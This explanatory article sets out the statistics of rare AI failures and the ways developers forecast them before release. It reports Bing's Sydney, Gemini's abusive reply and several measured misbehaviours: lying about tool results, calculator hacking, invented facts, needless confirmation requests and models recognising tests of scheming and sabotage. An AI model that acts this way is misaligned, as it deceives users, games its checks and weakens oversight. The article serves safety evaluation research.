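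OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. This is further evidence, from a developer's own agents, that early instructions can lose influence as the text grows. It suggests that some failures that look like bad intentions are partly failures of memory, although OpenAI did not report how much of the improvement came from this training.

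Internal use worked better here than it had for Claude Code. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the same model and tools it wanted to learn about, whereas many of Anthropic's staff were using a different version of the product from the public's. But staff are far fewer than the public and give a model different work, so a period of internal use without problems is weaker evidence about a general release.

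To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The test favoured the safeguards because OpenAI had designed them in response to incidents like these. OpenAI had also seen no serious safeguard failures in the several weeks since it restored access. This is better evidence because the tasks were new, but it covers only a short period and a limited group of users.

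## Rare but striking outputs at the scale of millions of users

Some failures occur without a faulty setting or a long conversation. A model that answers well almost every time may still, very rarely, write something absurd or cruel. Anyone who saw such a reply would recognise it as a failure, which was not true of many of the flattering replies of April 2025. But a test of ordinary size will probably not contain one. Researchers call the risk from such rare behaviours tail risk.

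### How much a clean test rules out

If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance of none. This is close to n × p when n × p is well below 1, but not when it is larger. If one reply in a million fails, a million replies contain one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because there is a 37% chance of none. The average is still one because there is a 26% chance of two or more. After three million replies, the chance of at least one failure is 95%.

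A tester has the opposite problem. She has run n tests without a failure and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. She can look for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent test trials with no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

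Passing 10,000 tests without a failure does not rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion prompts a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero. But a model that failed once in 10,000 replies, or 100,000 times a day, would still pass all 10,000 tests 37% of the time.

ChatGPT users sent more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, according to the OpenAI figure in Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) puts weekly users at 1.2 billion by September or October 2026. If each weekly user still sends about 4.3 messages a day, as in August 2025, the total is now an estimated 5 billion a day. That average may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a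 day six months after signing up, which would raise the average, but a large intake of new users would lower it.

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 1.5 million times a day across 5 billion daily messages, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it would fail no more than 1,000 times a day, a developer would need 15 million tests without a failure.

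Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the test prompts resemble what the public will type and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n.

### Why one answer per prompt hides the tail

The same prompt can get a good answer a thousand times and a bad one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer sampled from the model shows a given behaviour. If a model receives n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

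1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few high-risk prompts can account for nearly all of a model's risk of failure. If a model receives 1,000 prompts, of which 999 each have a one-in-a-million risk of failure and one has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one failure is just over 30%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer to each request. They took 313 harmful requests from a public test set, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and did not try to get round the models' refusals. They first collected one deterministic answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. They then drew 10,000 answers to each request at random,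 according to the model's probabilities, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer. A second model judged the answers.

| Model | Harmful on the single deterministic answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

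Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about five of the 313 requests when tested deterministically, but under repeated sampling it gave a harmful answer at least once to about 230. Repeating the deterministic test would not have revealed the others, because the model gives the same answer every time. The deterministic test also did not distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, although Llama gave harmful answers to noticeably more of the requests across 10,000 samples.

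The 74% is the share of requests that went wrong at least once in 10,000 answers, and some of them may have gone wrong only once. The judge's own mistakes could also inflate this figure. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests that received only safe answers as harmful. Errors on that scale are unlikely here, since the judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, its error rate would be about one in 50,000 answers, which is too low to produce 74% unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

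All five are small open models. Larger commercial models have had more safety training, and companies often add filters that check the replies, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The requests were also harmful ones, which are a small part of ordinary traffic. More generally, any model that chooses its words partly at random can answer a prompt safely once and still have a substantial chance of answering the same prompt harmfully.

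Rewording a request can also change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million. When it was asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the chance was 28%. That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but a large public will try many more than 25.

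A tester who can collect 10,000 answers therefore has to choose between more prompts and more answers to each. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice on only one prompt in 10,000, but does so half the time on that prompt. A test of 100 prompts with 100 answers each has about a 1% chance of including a bad prompt. A test of 10,000 different prompts with one answer each has a 39% chance of catching the fault. If every prompt instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous advice each time it is asked, the two tests are equally likely to catch it. For the same total number of answers, using more prompts never lowers the chance of finding a first failure, but realistic prompts on dangerous subjects take effort to write, while repeating them takes only computing time. Repetition also shows which prompts are risky.

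The best-known strange outputs include responses to both unusual and ordinary requests. Google's search summaries gave bad answers to questions that almost nobody had asked before, and its Gemini chatbot gave an appalling answer while helping with ordinary homework.

### Glue and rocks in Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google gave everyone in the United States access to AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results. Within days, people were sharing odd answers. One suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. Another recommended eating rocks for their minerals. Fortune (2024) reports that a reporter got this answer from their own query, so the evidence for it isn't limited to screenshots shared online.

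Google explained the errors in a post, *AI Overviews*, published on 30 May. The model works with the company's search system and should show only information that the top web results support. It therefore rarely invents facts, but it can misread a question, misread a page, or find no good pages. Google says that practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Hardly any serious pages discuss the question, but a satirical article does, and a company that sells geological software had republished it on its website. The summary repeated the joke and linked to it. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

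Google had tested the feature with red teams, on samples of typical queries and on a share of live searches. Neither the samples nor the live trial could include a question that nobody had typed. A red team might have thought of the question about rocks, but no team could try every absurd question. Once somebody asked it, the bad answer was probably quite likely, because the satirical page was one of the few that addressed the question.

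The publicity then changed what people searched for. Google noticed new, nonsensical queries that seemed designed to produce errors. In effect, the public was red-teaming the system on a very large scale, so the number of strange answers circulating that week is weak evidence of what people saw in ordinary searches, such as looking for a dentist.

Google reported finding content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. If a billion different queries produced overviews, that would be fewer than 143 violations. But the figure counts each query once, however many people typed it, so it can't be converted into a share of searches. It also covers only policy violations, such as harmful or obscene content, not all wrong answers. Google wrote that the feature was about as accurate as its older featured snippets but gave no number. Its figures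 therefore did not establish how often the summaries were wrong, although the shared examples gave no reason to think that the average summary was bad.

Google also claimed that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. Quartz had described a viral case in which an answer told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. If Google's claim covered that screenshot, its position is that the answer never appeared. Google has the search records and is well placed to know, but it also had an obvious interest in denying it, and outsiders could not inspect the records.

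Google advised people who saw a screenshot of a striking AI search answer to try the search themselves. Reproducing the answer is strong evidence that the screenshot is real, but failing to reproduce it is very weak evidence that the screenshot is fake. For a single test, the equation behind the rule of three gives 1 − p = 0.05, where p is the failure rate, so one clean search is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%. Google may also have changed the system since the screenshot was taken.

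Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and less use of satire and forum posts. It says it doesn't fix queries one by one, because it wants changes that also help with searches nobody has made yet. Soon afterward, according to 9to5Google, a developer searched for how much glue to add to pizza and was again advised to use it, this time based on news articles about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result before the answer disappeared.

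### Gemini's reply to a student

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing older adults. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, he had sent about 20 prompts when the chatbot called him a burden on society and asked him to die. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy says the message frightened him for more than a day, and his sister worries about what it might have done to someone who was alone and thinking of self-harm.

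The evidence that Gemini wrote this reply is better than for most viral outputs. The family published a link to the conversation, so anyone could read the ordinary questions that led up to the reply, and Google confirmed that the reply broke its policies. Some forum users suspected that the student had manipulated the chatbot. He denies it, and Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether this was possible.

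Google told Information Age that Gemini's abusive reply appeared to be an isolated incident, specific to that conversation, and told CBS News that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses. Neither statement gave a rate for such replies. Google could have estimated one by replaying the conversation up to the last question and generating 10,000 new replies. If none was abusive, the rule of three would put the risk at that point below 3 in 10,000. If 50 were, the homework conversation had exposed a serious problem that would probably recur with other students.

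An academic quoted by Information Age suggested that Gemini had picked up the negative theme of the conversation, which had turned to households without parents. This is plausible but untested, and a great many people discuss sad subjects with chatbots without getting such a reply. Google first disabled sharing and continuation of that one chat, which protected the family and anyone who had the link. It also said it had acted to prevent similar replies, but did not describe the action or measure its effect.

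### Kevin Roose and Bing

On 14 February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for two hours. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, describes how it called itself Sydney, listed destructive things it might like to do, and told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The newspaper put his column on its front page.

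Roose acknowledged that he was not an ordinary user. He told Thompson (2023) in a podcast interview that he had seen screenshots of strange replies and wanted to test the limits himself. He introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and asked the chatbot to describe its own and be as unfiltered as possible. Bing first answered that it did not know whether it had one, then produced a speech about wanting to be free and alive, with a warning that this was only an experiment. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, reads the conversation as improvised theatre in which the chatbot followed its partner's lead.

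The idea that Bing was playing a role explains its talk of a shadow self well, because Roose had more or less suggested that role. It explains the declarations of love less well. Roose told Bing that he was happily married and repeatedly tried to change the subject, but for much of an hour the chatbot kept returning to love. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice and then went back to asking whether he liked it. A good improviser would have dropped the subject when Roose resisted. The conversation is therefore weak evidence that Bing had sinister leanings, but considerably better evidence that it could get stuck on an unwelcome subject.

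Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He also said that most conversations in testing had been shorter and more focused. This largely undermines his claim, since a tester could also have talked to the chatbot about its feelings for two hours. Fortune (2023) reports that users had received hostile replies from Sydney months before Roose did. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

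A less famous exchange may be more relevant to ordinary use. Thompson mentions a user who asked Bing where a new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was 2022, and when the user corrected it, accused him of being rude and told him to apologise. He had not been trying to provoke Bing, so other people could easily have had the same argument.

### What a viral output proves

A genuine example proves that a behaviour can occur, so it refutes any claim that the model never does it. It gives almost no information about how often the behaviour occurs.

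The people who find striking failures are often looking for them, as Roose was, and their prompts differ from most users' prompts. People are also more likely to share a failure than a correct answer. The number of shared failures depends on the model, how many people use the product, how many of them post what they see and how amusing the failures are.

Suppose one chatbot writes a shocking reply once in a million and another once in 100 million, and each writes a billion replies a day. The first produces 1,000 shocking replies a day and the second 10. If one recipient in ten posts the reply, the second chatbot still produces one post a day on average, and has a 95% chance of at least one within three days. Because journalists need only one post for a story, both companies will have a scandal in the first week, even though the second chatbot writes shocking replies only a hundredth as often.

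One known failure sets a lower bound on the failure rate, by the same method that gave the upper bound. If a model has written N replies and at least one was bad, the lowest plausible rate is the one that would give a 5% chance of at least one failure, which is about 0.05/N. For a billion replies, that is one in 20 billion. A known failure doesn't set an upper bound by itself, because any number of others may have gone unreported.

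Trying the same prompt again is the easiest way to learn more. If ten attempts in a row all produce the failure, the probability that the prompt elicits it is at least 74%, with 95% confidence, because a prompt with a lower probability would produce ten failures in a row less than 5% of the time. The prompt's overall importance then depends on how many people will type something like it. Practically nobody asked about eating rocks until the story broke.

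### When one example is enough to act on

Developers can make some decisions without knowing how often a failure occurs. Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate and the harm of each failure, so if the harm is great enough, even a tiny rate justifies action. Jones and colleagues make this point about high-stakes risks, such as instructions for dangerous chemicals, where a single failure can be catastrophic. A developer who finds that a model has given complete and accurate instructions for a nerve agent should not wait to learn whether it does so once in a thousand or once in a million attempts, because a determined person can keep asking.

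A single example can also expose how a system is built. When Roose pressed Bing about its darkest wishes, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus. After he had read the message, a safety filter apparently deleted it and put an error notice in its place. This showed that the filter could act too late, and Microsoft could check that in its own code without measuring how often it happened. Similarly, the rocks answer showed that the search system could mistake satire for advice, which gave Google a class of queries to examine.

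The harm may also fall on one identifiable person. OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model invented allegations of sexual misconduct against Senator Marsha Blackburn, and that Google then removed the model from AI Studio, its platform for developers. Accurate answers about other senators would not undo the harm to her. One example was clearly enough to justify correcting or blocking the false claim. Withdrawing the whole model from the platform is harder to judge without knowing how often it invents crimes for other people, although a model that did so for one prominent politician might well do so for others.

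A broad remedy can also do harm, and how much depends on rates. Suppose a company responds to a reply like Gemini's with a filter that catches every abusive message but also blocks one harmless reply in 10,000. If abusive messages occur once in 100 million replies, then in every billion replies the filter stops 10 abusive messages and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. Blocking that many may still be justified to stop a message telling a reader to die, but not to stop a joke about glue, where the company would do better to fix the source of the joke.

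## Forecasting failures before release

By the rule of three, a test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but the real rate may be thousands of times lower. A developer deciding whether to release a model would rather have an estimate. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Angell and colleagues measure the risk of a single prompt using a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. OpenAI replays real conversations to a new model.

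### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions and it refuses them all. The requests can still differ in their elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. That chance may be one in 1,000 for one request and one in a billion for another. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast how likely the riskiest request would be to get a harmful answer if people sent 100,000 such requests.

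The testers first convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with the probability. It is −2.22 for a chance of one in 10,000, −1.93 for one in 1,000 and 0.37 for one in two. The testers then take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest marks the top 0.1% of prompts and the tenth marks the top 1%. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score at least ψ, the testers fit a straight line through the ten points:

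log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a nearly straight line at the highest levels. Jones and colleagues had only a loose argument for expecting this type, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

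To forecast for a larger number of prompts, let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n reaches. The share of prompts at that level is 1/n, and its logarithm is −log n. Putting this into the line gives

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The published formula has log n − b instead of log n + b. This appears to be a misprint, since it doesn't follow from the line above. The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

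For example, suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and the riskiest has a one in 1,000 chance. A line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. It forecasts a chance of about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000. If the testers had sent each of the ten riskiest test prompts once, the model would almost certainly have refused them all, yet the testers could forecast that one of 100,000 users will send a prompt that gets a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts. With the misprinted sign, the same line would give the tenth-riskiest prompt a 97% chance, although the testers had measured it at one in 10,000.

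Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, fitted the line on samples of 100 to 1,000, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

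But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A line fitted to only ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample.

The researchers usually measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate that in a single step, although a real answer can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

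They also applied the method to system prompts. They generated 100,000 that gave a model various jobs and personalities, then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. When no system prompt in the test sample had pushed that probability above one half, the average error rose to 0.14. A developer most needs a forecast in those cases, because the test has found nothing wrong.

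Jones and colleagues checked the method's forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking them at the scale of a real chatbot would take millions or billions of prompts. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the public will send. If testers write 1,000 requests in careful English, the method forecasts what would happen with many more such requests, but it doesn't allow for people who write in slang or who change their wording after each refusal. The researchers suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would help more with slang than with people who keep rewording refused requests.

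### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The straight-line method needs an elicitation probability for each prompt, and measuring a small one by brute force takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events.

The tester makes a second version of the model that gives harmful answers often, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the real model writes answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from k answers is

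estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) scales down each harmful answer according to how much more readily the copy writes it than the real model does.

Suppose a prompt can get only two harmful answers. The real model writes answer A with probability 0.00008 and answer B with probability 0.00002, so its total risk is one in 10,000. The unsafe copy writes A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time. A tester draws ten answers from the copy and gets A three times, B twice and harmless answers five times. Each A counts for 0.00008/0.3, or about 0.000267, and each B counts for 0.00002/0.2, or 0.0001. The total is 0.001, and dividing it by ten gives 0.0001, which matches the true risk. If the tester had drawn four A's and one B, the estimate would have been 0.000117, which is still close. She would have learned almost nothing from ten answers from the real model, since all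 ten would be harmless 99.9% of the time.

To make the unsafe copy, Angell and colleagues added a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, based on the difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples. The copy rarely misbehaves if they add too little, but adding too much makes it write things the real model would never write, which count for almost nothing after the correction. They therefore searched for the best strength on a tenth of the prompts. To keep the copy from straying too far from the real model, they also let the real model influence the choice of words or take over partway through an answer.

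On the harmful requests described earlier, estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer. This reduction is much smaller than in the example with two answers because real answers can take an enormous number of forms, and the ratio varies widely among them. The method also worked for flattery and false statements, using 20 leading questions for each, and reduced the number of samples most where the bad answers were rarest.

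The 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check estimates for very rare answers reliably. Angell and colleagues left out prompts for which those samples contained no harmful answer, and confirming an estimate such as 1 in 8 million for the request about xenophobic attitudes would require many millions of samples. An estimate can also be far too low if the copy misbehaves in different ways from the original. For example, a copy made to comply with criminal requests would probably be of little use for estimating how often the model tells a student to die.

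The researchers then used the estimates to forecast the risk from prompts they had not tested. If F is the share of tested prompts whose risk is below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. If 99.9% of tested prompts are below the level, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including one above it. They measured 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the forecasts for the other 70% were reliable. This was a fairly easy test, because the wordings appear to have been divided at random, so most of the original requests would have had wordings in both parts.

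The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The experiments covered only single prompts and models that answer without reasoning first. Like the straight-line method, it can't predict which prompts people will send.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation deals with that problem by taking its prompts from past use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

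1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions that a grading model will use for each kind, and measures how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
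5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the rates with the forecasts.

Suppose someone planning a trip to Porto has asked the old model about trains and then about hotels near the station. OpenAI would keep the conversation up to the question about hotels and replace the old model's answer with one from the new model, so nobody would have to think of testing questions about Porto.

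Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. They excluded business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The 20 kinds did not include flattery or the mentions of goblins that were becoming more common in GPT-5.4 at the time, although a grader could have counted both.

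### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with the hard prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods applied in 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show any change. The hard prompts also missed the one case that the simulation missed. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

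Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. The table shows some of these forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
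| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation predicted a large fall, so its forecast was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

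Across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. OpenAI gives the example of a forecast of 15 or 6.67 for a true rate of 10. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecast that only separated the common from the rare would also have a high correlation.

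A better standard is to assume that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in the last model. Overall, the simulation was not significantly better than this. It scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of its errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change was bound to be wrong for those behaviours, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. The simulation did better for only three of the nine more stable behaviours.

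The researchers publicly filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts and tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors, and the corrections made both comparisons less favourable to the simulation. The table gives the p-value at each stage, meaning the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better.

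| Forecasts | Against the last model's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not beat either comparison by the usual 5% standard. The final result against hard prompts barely meets that standard, but the researchers write that it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. They disclosed all of this in the paper. In its public summary, OpenAI described the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered and did not mention the update.

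To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The simulated rates should have matched the real ones, because neither the model nor the mix of conversations had changed. For the worst forecasts they did not match, so most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves the public, and they have since changed this.

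The mix of conversations caused smaller errors. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. The researchers concluded that conversations from the last few weeks would probably have been a better starting point than those from the longer periods they used.

Williams and colleagues found that the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, which is the audit's only success so far. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result doesn't show whether the audit would find something subtler. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour was more common than about one in 35,000, but this assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears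 at least ten times.

### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also gives the model few clues that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make it behave better and so look safer than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

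Models' suspicion that they are being tested has also made some tests hard to interpret. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which describes tests by the outside company Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think its results were much evidence either way.

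Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model could tell tests from ordinary use. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked it to label each one. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% from simulated ones. Obvious features of the format, such as questions written like exam papers, often revealed that a record came from a test. The real conversations it labelled as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

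The figure of nearly 100% is evidence that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not that it noticed during the test or changed its behaviour. The researchers therefore searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. These appeared in 26.8% of the tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer or user), compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Almost all the remarks in scheming tests came from one large set of tests about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%. In several other scheming tests, the rate was zero. No such remarks appeared in tests of ability, such as mathematics problems, even though the model could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

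A broader measure counted any reasoning about how someone might check or score the model's work. Such reasoning appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward hacking tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. The simulation did much better than traditional tests on all three measures. However, the researchers used ordinary chats for these comparisons, and an agent that uses tools has more ways to notice that its surroundings are not real.

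### Imitating the tools

Williams and colleagues replayed the work of agents that use tools by having a second model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

The imitation was poor when the second model had to guess. The researchers then gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the program's files from the time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For example, the imitator could open the real file when the new model asked to see it, and could reproduce a network failure from the original session.

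To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no help, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all four kinds of help. Guessing would give 50%, so the model could no longer tell them apart. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

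This is good evidence that a developer can simulate such work, but it comes from favourable conditions. OpenAI had a complete copy of the files for these sessions, which a developer would not have for most customers. The imitator's best source was the record of the original session, which helps less when the new model does something quite different, and a model that takes unexpected actions is the one a developer most needs to test. The researchers also used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not report how that forecast compared with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

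### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat its simulation. They can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

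Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give a fuller account of when such forecasting works in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They added two more models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a 50% increase. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in response to the old conversations at about its real rate, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

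Forecasts based on WildChat were much worse for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Forecast errors for these six categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Because most of the conversations are so short, they also offer little help with drift.

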